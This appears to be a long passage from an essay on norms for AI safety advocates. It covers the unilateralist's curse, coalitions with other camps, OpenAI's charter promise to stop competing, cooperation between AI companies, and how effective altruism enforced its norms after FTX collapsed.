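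Bostrom and colleagues proposed that when any member of a group can act alone, each should become less willing to do so, by enough to remove the bias toward action if everyone did the same. Members can pool what they know, or lower their own estimates to allow for being the most optimistic person in the group. They can also keep their opinions but leave the decision to the group, a policy summarised in the paper as "comply in action, defy in thought". American biologists did something like this in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the following year could agree on guidelines.

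It is less clear who should get a vote. Limiting the vote to those capable of the act leaves out the people the act would affect. It also leaves out anyone who judged the act harmful and so never acquired the means to do it. That is a serious problem for AI, because people who thought it too dangerous to build the most powerful models mostly didn't found companies to do so. A vote among the companies building them would probably favour going ahead.

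The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block a good plan. If a worthwhile pause needs all ten companies to agree, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will refuse. Requiring unanimity would therefore make a pause much harder to achieve.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that many people who acted alone, such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, did a great deal of good, and that people are already under heavy pressure to conform. Bostrom and colleagues conceded that history might not support their principle. They discussed Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved, and suggested that a vote including outsiders might have supported him. One reader of the objection added that the curse assumes everyone seeks the common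 good, whereas many of those who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed.

For an AI safety advocate, distinguishing between speaking and doing something irreversible seems more useful than a general rule against acting alone. Others can answer a warning she publishes, but nobody can take back a published method for making models more dangerous.

### Researchers who work on present harms

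Deborah Raji told Politico in 2023 that the focus on speculative dangers was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called it "speculative science fiction" that bordered on fearmongering. He thought Congress would probably deal with AI once and then lose interest. If so, the time legislators spent on extinction would leave them less time for harms people were already suffering.

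Jeffrey Hiday of RAND replied that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. They can, but Venkatasubramanian was worried about Congress's attention, which is much scarcer.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this dispute in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in three survey experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. This suggests that the public can worry about both, but not that a Senate committee with limited time can hear about both, so Venkatasubramanian's objection still stands in such settings.

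Advocates who control access to that time can share it. An adviser who helps choose the witnesses for a hearing can suggest both Raji and someone who fears extinction. She can also tell the senator what Raji would say against her own view. Schubert and Cotton-Barratt recommended volunteering important counter-arguments.

The two camps have worked together most easily against a common opponent. In 2025 civil rights organisations, child-safety campaigners and AI safety groups all opposed a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. None of these groups had to give anything up. SB 53, the California law that protects some AI company whistleblowers, was a somewhat harder case. Its sponsors included Encode and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power. The law combined rules on catastrophic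 risk with plans for a public computing cluster, but it did nothing about biased hiring software, so a campaigner like Grace would still have to wait for her clause.

### Supporters of faster development

People who want AI to advance faster often value things that safety advocates value too, such as new medicines and freedom from needless permit requirements. The two groups could therefore agree to a compromise that places few rules on most developers and strict rules on the makers of the most powerful models.

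SB 53 came close to such a trade. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, had sponsored a tougher bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 after strong opposition from technology companies. Wiener dropped the earlier bill's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure and imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Advocates accepted much less than they had wanted and got a law. But they made these concessions only after losing, so the case is better evidence that they were able to compromise than that they were eager to.

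A compromise also needs a willing partner, and an advocate can't trade with someone who wants nothing she has. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that Trump rejects any slowdown because he thinks China would take the lead, and that Sacks thinks fears of extinction are exaggerated. Schubert and Cotton-Barratt thought it could be right to stop being friendly or cooperative towards people who behave badly, preferably while explaining why. But they wanted to keep honesty and integrity even then, because everyone else relies on those too.

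Opponents on one question may become partners on another. Senator Ted Cruz championed the 2025 proposal to block state AI laws. InfoCom reports that by September 2026 he was working with Senate Republican leader John Thune and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would let the commerce secretary test new models for safety before release. Advocates who had insulted Cruz in 2025 would have had a harder time helping him with the bill's details.

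### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race that left no time for safety. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

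The promise left OpenAI to decide whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was ahead. A company with investors and thousands of staff has reasons to answer no to each question. Two leading companies could also each believe the other should stop.

Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, put the promise at the top of his safety demands when Microsoft was negotiating its 2019 investment, according to passages by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the New Yorker that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16* (2026). Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found that it gave Microsoft the power to block mergers. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. He said that Altman denied the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman doesn't remember this. OpenAI could still have stopped its own work and lent its staff to a rival, but a merger, the most complete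 form of assistance, would have needed Microsoft's consent.

Amodei left the following year and co-founded Anthropic. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the split between the two companies for a race towards ever more powerful models. The Information reported that when OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in 2024, it asked investors not to back several rivals, including Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. In April 2026 OpenAI told investors that its computing capacity gave it an advantage over Anthropic (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic*, 2026). Neither act broke the promise, which allows competition until a rival is close to AGI. But a company that expected to help a safety-minded rival one day would have little reason to discourage investors from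 funding it.

The promise's present status is unclear. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had opposed OpenAI's plans to restructure, discussed the final terms on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025. According to the episode's summary, the charter, including its commitment to stop and assist, remained binding after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had negotiated those terms. Five months later, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out new principles without mentioning the commitment, as Euronews (2026) noted. Altman wrote that OpenAI expected to need periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts". He promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles changed, but he didn't explain this omission. As of June 2026, OpenAI still had the charter on its website and had neither repeated the promise nor publicly withdrawn it.

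There is no public record of OpenAI ever acting on the promise. Nobody is known to have claimed during the merger talks of November 2023 that Anthropic was about to build AGI. The promise therefore reaches at most the third stage of the adoption ladder. OpenAI put it in writing, but no outsider is known to check whether a rival has met the condition.

Altman and Greg Brockman later gave a reason to prefer a different kind of cooperation, arguing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". If every company stopped and helped the leader, that leader would have enormous power and no rival to check it. This is a serious pluralist objection to the 2018 promise, though it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep competing.

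### What rival companies have done together

Some cooperation has gone beyond promises. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models and published the results, including unflattering ones. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described reported talks in September 2026 on making such tests part of a legally binding agreement. Each company would test the other's commercial models without keeping the data it collected. The companies had not yet completed the deal.

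OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also discussing common safety standards. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*, the talks began after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body in July, modelled on the organisation that regulates stockbrokers under federal supervision. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, gave no details about the talks. Employees of the leading companies had already shown that they could work together, in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.

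Secrecy matters because agreements between competitors can hurt everyone else. Lawyers quoted by InfoCom warned that a joint slowdown might break American competition law, which restricts agreements to limit output. Amodei wanted the government to consider an exemption for safety, while Lehane thought the companies didn't need one. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, feared that the leading companies would write safety rules that kept them ahead.

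Some evidence supports Gomez. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information to stop Chinese competitors from extracting results from their models. Sharing this information could make AI safer, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but it certainly protects the companies' products. Cross-testing is more reassuring, because each company lets a rival look for its faults.

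In a post, Altman and Brockman called for common standards that would limit how far AI surpasses human abilities. They proposed measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* notes that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures and that the post proposed no way to enforce the limits. It also notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Amodei had published proposals for laws only hours before the post.

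Both companies offered their own delays as evidence of good faith. OpenAI pointed to its September pause, which it said had seriously hurt its competitive position, and Anthropic pointed to its six-week postponement of training for new models. OpenAI's pause followed a series of security breaches, so it may have had little choice. Anthropic said no safety incident prompted its postponement, so its delay is better evidence of willingness to slow down, though outsiders can't rule out commercial reasons.

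### Whether cooperation favours the powerful

Critics of cooperation can use the earlier numbers against it. Suppose Omar has far more money than Grace and would win a fight 90% of the time. He can then expect 9.2 units from fighting and she can expect 2.8. He offers her a bill with his clause at full strength and hers at 20%, which gives him 10.4 units and her 4, so both gain by agreeing. Omar has been honest and kept his word, but the deal still favors him because he would probably have won the fight. The same thing can happen when a small campaign group negotiates with an AI company.

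Talks can also delay opposition that might have worked. If Grace spent a year organising and raised her chance of winning to 50%, she could expect 6 units from a fight, which is better than Omar's offer. A company that expects its critics to grow stronger has a reason to keep them talking while it trains its next model.

Cooperation doesn't require Grace to accept the offer or stop campaigning while she considers it. Schubert and Cotton-Barratt thought people should generally refuse unreasonable demands, partly because meeting them encourages more. Grace can negotiate in good faith, set a deadline and tell Omar that she will oppose the bill if they don't agree. If her bargaining position has no prospect of improving, refusing to deal would only get less for her clause.

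This answers the charge that cooperation means surrender, but it doesn't make the bargain fair. Omar would have to offer more than Grace can force from him, as pluralism requires of the stronger side. He should also be slow to call her campaign uncooperative, since he gains if she stops.

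## Who enforces the norms

If Omar broke his promise to support Grace's clause, she could warn other campaigners about him, but she would have nowhere to lodge a complaint. A medical regulator can stop a bad doctor from practising because doctors need its licence, but nobody needs a licence to be an effective altruist or to work on AI safety. Enforcement therefore falls to people who control something the advocate wants, such as a conference place, a grant or a job. Each of them can withhold it but can't make the others do the same.

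### What each gatekeeper can do

Suppose Nadia, a policy fellow, is working on a licensing bill with a clause that gives large AI companies a quick licence. A friend at one of these companies secretly wrote the clause, and Nadia presented it to her senator as her own work.

| Means | Who decides | What they could do about Nadia | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from events | The Centre for Effective Altruism, for its own conferences | Refuse her a place | The centre's chief executive and board |
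| Loss of grants | Staff of the foundation that funds her non-profit | Cut the grant or make it conditional on her leaving | The donors whose money it is |
| Public criticism | Anyone | Publish what happened | Nobody, unless she sues |
| Complaint channels | Whoever receives the complaint | Listen, advise and pass it on | Usually their own employer |
| Employers' rules | The non-profit and the senator | Dismiss her or end her placement | The non-profit's board, the Senate's ethics committee and voters |
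| Board oversight | The non-profit's directors | Replace a manager who covered for her | Regulators and courts |

The senator could end Nadia's placement in an afternoon without knowing or caring what effective altruism is. A conference ban would hardly affect Nadia, since she can draft laws without attending. The foundation has more power, but it pays the non-profit, not Nadia, so cutting the grant would also punish fellows who did nothing wrong. A critic could harm her badly without hearing her side, and might be mistaken.

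Enforcement depends on somebody finding out. Nadia and her friend are unlikely to report themselves, and a colleague who notices has to decide whom to tell.

### The Community Health team

The colleague could go to the Community Health team, the closest thing effective altruism has to a complaints office. In October 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism listed five people on the team. Julia Wise, a former social worker, leads it. Catherine Low, Charlotte Darnell and Jonathan Mannhart take complaints as community liaisons, and Marta Strzyga runs projects and internal systems.

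According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *What does “community health” mean?*, they handle harm between people in the movement, advise on risky projects, including policy work, and try to improve the movement's norms. They don't act as the centre's human resources department or run admissions to its conferences, though they often advise on whom to admit.

In *The community health team's work on interpersonal harm in the community*, Wise (2022) explained how she deals with a complaint. If the person complaining agrees, she asks the accused for their side, and sometimes she helps the two talk or passes on an apology. She may then do nothing, discuss the behaviour with the person responsible, keep that person out of the centre's events or inform other organisations. Very rarely, the team warns the public.

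People who complain often do not want the accused to know they did. Wise gave the example of "Steve", a composite of several real people. His former partner found him intimidating, and people from groups he used to attend called him pushy. None of them would let Wise tell him who had complained. She barred him from the centre's events and could not give him details. Wise admitted that this would be unfair if the accusations were false, and that hearing from the accused sometimes changes her view considerably. But fewer people would come to her if she broke confidences.

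Steve got no more of a hearing than Sam Altman did. Losing a conference place is a much smaller penalty than losing a job, so a rougher procedure is easier to defend. That defence is weaker if the complaint also reaches people who award grants. One reader quoted a 2021 email in which Wise wrote that funders asked for her impressions of people, and that it was hard to keep complaints made to the centre separate from what funders heard. The reader acknowledged that the practice might have changed. If it continues, an applicant could lose a grant without learning that anyone had complained.

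Wise also published anonymized summaries of a year's cases, from roughly 2021. She counted 19, although her list has 20 entries. Most concerned personal conduct, such as threats, unwanted touching or alleged abuse. She kept two people out of conferences, and moderators including Wise removed another from a Facebook group. In three cases she considered the complaint and took no action.

Three of the entries involved grant-makers. One grant-maker had heard a vague report of misconduct by someone in its field. Wise traced the report to its source, found that the original concern was less serious than the report made it sound, and told the grant-maker so. Otherwise, that person might have lost their funding because of a rumour. None of the summaries describes someone misusing a government post, a board seat or a job at an AI company.

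### Whether the team is independent

The centre employs and manages the team, and a complaint about Wise would go to the centre's head, Zach Robinson. The centre acknowledges in its published rules that the team cannot impartially judge its own managers, the leaders of Effective Ventures or anyone who controls a major part of its funding. In those cases the staff consult the centre's leadership or lawyers, who might hire an outsider for a second opinion. The people who decide whether to hire an outsider may therefore depend on the same funder or report to the same board.

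People who complain also have to consider who else might be told. Under the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024), the team might have to tell Effective Ventures, then the centre's parent organisation, about serious misconduct by a member of Effective Ventures' staff or one of its trustees. Before complaining, a person could check whether someone worked there by emailing an assistant from a throwaway address and including a few extra names to hide which one they were asking about.

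Critics have accused the team of being both too harsh and too lenient. One commenter on Wise, Low and Darnell's *Contact people for the EA community* wrote that the team had speculated about them with members of their national group, that those members never got in touch, and that their own work in the movement had stagnated. A team member apologised and explained that confidentiality sometimes prevents staff from discussing a concern with the person it is about.

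The charge of leniency centres on Owen Cotton-Barratt, a co-author of the essay on considerateness and a trustee of Effective Ventures' British charity. He resigned after allegations of sexual misconduct. The charities' boards then had a law firm investigate, and the firm found further evidence of misconduct. The team had received reports about him, and Wise has publicly discussed her handling of them. Because he had been on the board of the charity that employed the team, the case tested the team's independence as well as its judgement. Afterwards, according to *Community health and special projects updates*, Low re-examined the reports, and the team asked outsiders to review anonymised cases and sought advice from ombudspeople, human resources specialists and an employment lawyer.

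### Authority over policy and company posts

The team has no authority over how people behave in government or AI companies. Wise and colleagues describe a fictionalised case in which a group's organiser worried that a new member lacked the skills to lobby politicians. The team suggested how to explain the risks and steer the member towards easier projects, but took no direct action.

In 2023 Ben Pace of Lightcone Infrastructure published complaints by former employees of Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety projects. Nonlinear disputed them at length. In a comment on *Closing notes on Nonlinear investigation*, a manager on the Community Health team agreed with Pace that "we aren't the EA police". But the manager said the team has some influence because it advises on many decisions, and that it uses what it knows far more often than critics suppose.

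The team could keep Nadia out of a conference and answer a funder who asked about her, but it could not demand her emails from the senator's office or question her friend's employer. Its sanctions matter most to people who still need the movement, such as a student hoping for a first grant. They would hardly inconvenience the founder of a large AI company, who has more money than most of the funders the team advises.

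### What leaders heard about Bankman-Fried

FTX was the hardest test of these arrangements because many of the possible enforcers depended on Sam Bankman-Fried's donations. He was also an insider who had sat on the Centre for Effective Altruism's board and was among the largest early donors to the centre and to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reports that four Alameda executives confronted him in April 2018. They had written a document accusing him of misreporting figures and lying for his own gain. When he refused to step down, they left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees. At least three people warned William MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. In an email that TIME reviewed, a senior figure wrote that MacAskill had dismissed such concerns as "rumor".

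MacAskill has said the complaints he heard about Sam Bankman-Fried concerned poor management and appetite for risk, while TIME's sources say people also told him about dishonesty. The difference matters because a bad manager can still be an acceptable donor. But on either account, the complaints gave leaders a reason to ask more questions before tying the movement's reputation to Bankman-Fried.

The centre's board had the power to act, but Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* reported that trustees considered allegations of unethical business practices and took no action. One of TIME's sources described an internal investigation in 2019 that MacAskill helped conduct. Bankman-Fried left the board that year. MacAskill later explained only that the trustees had decided to reform the board and that Bankman-Fried had agreed to leave.

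If his departure was a sanction, nobody outside the centre could have known, because it gave no public warning. Within three years, two of the people who had heard the complaints were working with his Future Fund, MacAskill as an adviser and Nick Beckstead as its head. A secret penalty may protect the board that imposes it, but not the next organisation the person approaches.

Leaders had another chance in July 2022. *The New Yorker* later reported that someone told a private Slack group of leaders that a government body was investigating Bankman-Fried, and warned that his reputation might get much worse. A member of the group recalled little response beyond thanks. MacAskill said he didn't remember seeing the message. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, a critical 2024 review of the public record, notes that no leader had publicly explained what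 anyone did about the warning. Even this critic thought it very unlikely that leaders knew of the fraud or should have foreseen fraud on that scale.

### The investigation and its one published finding

In December 2022 Effective Ventures asked the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz's lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, read tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. That December, Robinson (2023) announced in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* that the lawyers had found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures was aware of the criminal fraud. Halperin (2023), writing for Mintz, confirmed this and added that three of Bankman-Fried's accomplices had testified that only they and Bankman-Fried knew.

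The finding is credible, but it doesn't address the main complaint. TIME's sources had accused leaders of ignoring evidence that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, not of knowing about a crime. MacAskill and Beckstead had declined to answer TIME's detailed questions while the investigation was under way, and when it ended, Effective Ventures published nothing about how either man had handled the warnings. The public learned more about how OpenAI's directors had behaved, even from the short summary of WilmerHale's review.

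*Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson 2024) gives several reasons for commissioning the investigation. The charities wanted to prepare for possible lawsuits, to show the British regulator that they were acting, and to learn whether anyone had done something that should affect whether that person held an influential position. Enforcement requires answering that last question, but outsiders can't tell whether Mintz answered it or whether anyone acted on the answer.

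Robinson gives two reasons for withholding the details: some witnesses had not agreed to publication, and publishing could waive legal privilege, the protection that keeps communications with lawyers out of court. These are good reasons not to release interview notes, but weaker reasons for releasing no account of the mistakes. Rob Bensinger, whom the 2024 review quotes, argued that investigators can publish the broad outline and many details while protecting innocent people.

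Rebecca Kagan resigned from the board of Effective Ventures' American charity over how leaders behaved before and after FTX collapsed. She wrote that some had ignored warning signs and promoted Bankman-Fried, and were then uninterested in reform. She called for an outside investigation with public results.

Robinson doubts that a new investigation would work. The Mintz investigation and related work had cost more than $750,000 in legal fees. Without the power to compel testimony, the investigator would have to promise witnesses confidentiality, and would then struggle to publish anything convincing. He also thinks that sceptics would not trust an investigator from inside effective altruism, while an outsider would misunderstand the movement or fail to persuade it.

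Good witnesses are hard to find, because insiders may not be believed and outsiders may not understand the movement. But if that disqualified both groups, nobody could ever hold the movement's leaders to account. Courts and regulators judge unfamiliar institutions all the time, and one was already examining Effective Ventures.

### The Charity Commission and the money

The Charity Commission regulates charities in England and Wales and can compel them to hand over documents. Effective Ventures' British charity reported the FTX collapse to it on 19 November 2022, and the Commission opened a statutory inquiry a month later. It used its powers several times to get information from the trustees and third parties. Its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) sets out the results.

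The Commission's findings were fairly favourable to the trustees, concluding that they had acted "diligently and quickly". The trustees had set the FTX money aside, approached the National Crime Agency in case it was the proceeds of crime, and excluded the two trustees with FTX connections from decisions about it.

The Commission was more critical of the charity's earlier governance. The same two trustees had also held roles at FTX's foundation, which made it unclear whom they were acting for at any given time. Nobody had trained trustees to recognise a conflict of interest, and until October 2022 new trustees did not have to disclose one. The charity had not followed its own financial policies consistently as its income grew. The Commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over FTX's money or of any trustee acting against the charity's interests. It gave the charity formal advice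 and penalised nobody.

Effective Ventures (2024) announced that the inquiry had "found no wrongdoing". The Commission did not use that phrase, and its conclusion also refers to "weaknesses within the charity and its governance". The inquiry examined one charity's assets and management, and did not cover whether the movement's leaders should have acted on warnings about a donor in 2018.

The two Effective Ventures charities paid FTX's bankruptcy estate a total of $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid about $4.2 million, which leaves about $22.5 million for the American one. The money came only from FTX's donations or from donors who had agreed to this use of their gifts.

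The Commission took no part in the settlement, but the charities still faced legal pressure. The estate had claims against them, and its lawyers could have sued. The charities accepted an obligation to repay under that pressure, so the repayment is little evidence of what they would have done without it.

### Reforms, voluntary and otherwise

Robinson states that no recommendation from the Commission prompted any of Effective Ventures' reforms. That may be literally true, since most of the reforms came before the Commission reported. But he also writes that the Commission looks more favourably on charities that act early, so the inquiry could influence the charities before it recommended anything.

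| Step | What brought it about |
|---|---|
| Bankman-Fried's conviction, sentence and forfeiture | Prosecutors, a jury and a judge |
| Documents handed to the Charity Commission | The Commission's legal powers |
| Repayment of $26.8 million | A settlement with an estate that could have sued |
| The Mintz investigation | The charities' decision, partly to prepare for lawsuits and satisfy the regulator |
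| Conflict-of-interest disclosure by new trustees | The British charity's decision, a month before the collapse |
| Background checks on large donors | The charities' decision, after the collapse |
| The break-up of Effective Ventures | The boards' decision, partly to stop one project's legal troubles from endangering the others |

The charities began to check anyone likely to give more than $50,000, and they keep a private list of people whose money they won't accept. Robinson thinks uncovering the fraud would have taken expert auditors, so these checks would probably have missed it. The commercial database the charities use relies mainly on legal cases and published reports, so it would have held little about Bankman-Fried in early 2022. But the charities now also give more weight to a donor's character, which could have mattered because Bankman-Fried's former colleagues had complained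 about his.

Trustees must now disclose conflicts at each vote, and they receive annual reminders. Robinson admits that the boards' culture had not encouraged trustees to ask each other to stand aside. He says they are now more comfortable doing so, and he worries slightly that they recuse themselves too often. Board candidates give character references, and the charities also contact former colleagues whom the candidates didn't nominate. The charities consult the Community Health team too, so its staff have some say over who will supervise their employer.

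Both boards replaced all their members, and Robinson told the Washington Post that the change was part of institutional reform. The 2024 review objected that Kagan had left because she thought reform was lacking. In his longer account, Robinson's reasons for the departures include disagreement with the leadership, burnout, a misconduct claim and recusals that left trustees unable to contribute. Because members left for such different reasons, the turnover is weak evidence of how far the reform went.

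These rules covered Effective Ventures and its projects, which numbered about a dozen when FTX collapsed. As the projects become independent, each can keep, change or drop the rules. The break-up makes one scandal less likely to endanger all the projects, but it also removes a board that could impose a rule on all of them.

### Why people keep quiet

An early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement, helped by his closeness to MacAskill, discouraged people who wanted to work in it later from speaking against him. Another source said he threatened critics by telling them that leaders would believe him over them. When a few organisations provide most of the grants and jobs, a critic who offends one of them may have nowhere else to apply. The centre has made more diverse funding one of its goals, according to *CEA is growing again*.

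Friendship also hinders enforcement. Bankman-Fried and MacAskill had known each other since 2013, and people naturally give old friends the benefit of the doubt. Robinson notes that the trustees who best understand the movement tend to have the most conflicts of interest, because its members' social and working lives overlap. Low, who hears complaints for the Community Health team, also advises EA Funds, which awards grants. Her knowledge could help the fund avoid a bad grant, but her advisory role could make applicants reluctant to confide in her.

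Libel law also discourages people from speaking publicly. Nonlinear threatened to sue for libel before Pace published his article. In England, where Effective Ventures has one of its charities, someone who publishes a damaging accusation generally has to prove that it is true or establish another defence, such as public interest. American law protects critics of public figures better, but even a successful defence can be ruinously expensive. Passing on a warning privately is less risky, but the warning then usually reaches fewer people.

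Effective Ventures also restricted what its own people could say, for legal reasons. In November and December 2022, staff and trustees needed central approval for any public statement about FTX. Robinson says MacAskill repeatedly tried to post about it and the charities' lawyers strongly advised against letting him. The charities loosened the policy slightly in late December and much further in February 2023. When managers had time to question the legal advice, they often found it broader than necessary. Robinson remains unsure whether the policy was a mistake, but he thinks it seriously damaged the community's understanding of what had happened and its trust in leaders.

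Rowe's May 2026 post shows that a person can hold back from publishing even when no lawyer or threat is involved. He regretted never publishing his draft about Carrick Flynn's campaign. Four years later he felt a steadier pressure, as people urged him to move to San Francisco to gain influence and offered him highly paid jobs that he could not see benefiting the world. His account reflects one man's memory and mood, but the warm response to it suggests that others share his unease and that people can now express it in public. He accused no particular person of anything, however, so his post gave nobody a case to investigate.

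In the discussion that followed, Nick Laing complained that forum readers dismiss conflicts of interest and tell critics to argue about the substance instead. He thought people should give somewhat less weight to the views of those who have money or power at stake, and cited Karnofsky's defence of Anthropic's weakened safety policy as an example. Another reader doubted that the forum had this habit and asked for cases. Ben West said that the people he had heard from who regretted their work on making AI more capable usually knew they disagreed with their leaders but thought leaving would be worse. He would rather give such people something to do once they realise a colleague is corrupt than train them to spot corruption.

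Rowe suggested keeping different kinds of power separate, so that people with a lot of money don't also gain great cultural influence, or vice versa. This would have helped with Bankman-Fried, who was at different times a trustee, a major donor and the movement's public hero. Rowe thought it would be hard to do, especially for people with little power.

### Where a worried employee can go

Employees of AI companies have better channels for reporting concerns than they had in 2022. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to let staff report catastrophic dangers anonymously inside the company, to send monthly updates to whoever made the report, and to inform senior officers and directors at least quarterly. The European Union's AI Office opened its own whistleblowing channel in November 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit, has set up a service that lets insiders anonymously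 ask independent experts how serious a concern is.

Effective Ventures improved its internal channel too. It named several contacts, including a man and a woman with different degrees of involvement in the movement, and set up anonymous forms that go straight to the boards. British staff could also get independent advice. The charities said they could not promise complete confidentiality, since an investigation may need to reveal who complained.

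None of this would help much with Nadia's clause. Her colleague has no catastrophic danger to report, and an AI company's hotline is no use to someone who works for a senator. The colleague's best choice would be to go to the senator or the Senate's ethics committee, since both have power over Nadia. The former Alameda staff of 2018 would have a similar problem today, because they wanted to warn charities about a donor who ran a different company. They could take their concerns to the Community Health team, but it would have to consult its own leadership if he was a major funder.

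### Whether anyone lost a position

Robinson's account, the Commission's report and the 2024 review name nobody the movement dismissed or excluded for misusing institutional influence. Oliver Habryka said he had repeatedly asked whether any staff had lost their jobs because of lessons from FTX and had learned of none, though he allowed a small chance that he had missed someone. MacAskill and Beckstead left without any published finding against them, and Cotton-Barratt resigned over his personal conduct, not his use of a charity's money or authority.

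Some people may have been sanctioned privately and never publicly named. A funder may have stopped returning someone's calls, or the charities may have added someone to their list of unwelcome donors. Kagan left openly because of how leaders had handled FTX, but she was the one asking for an investigation.
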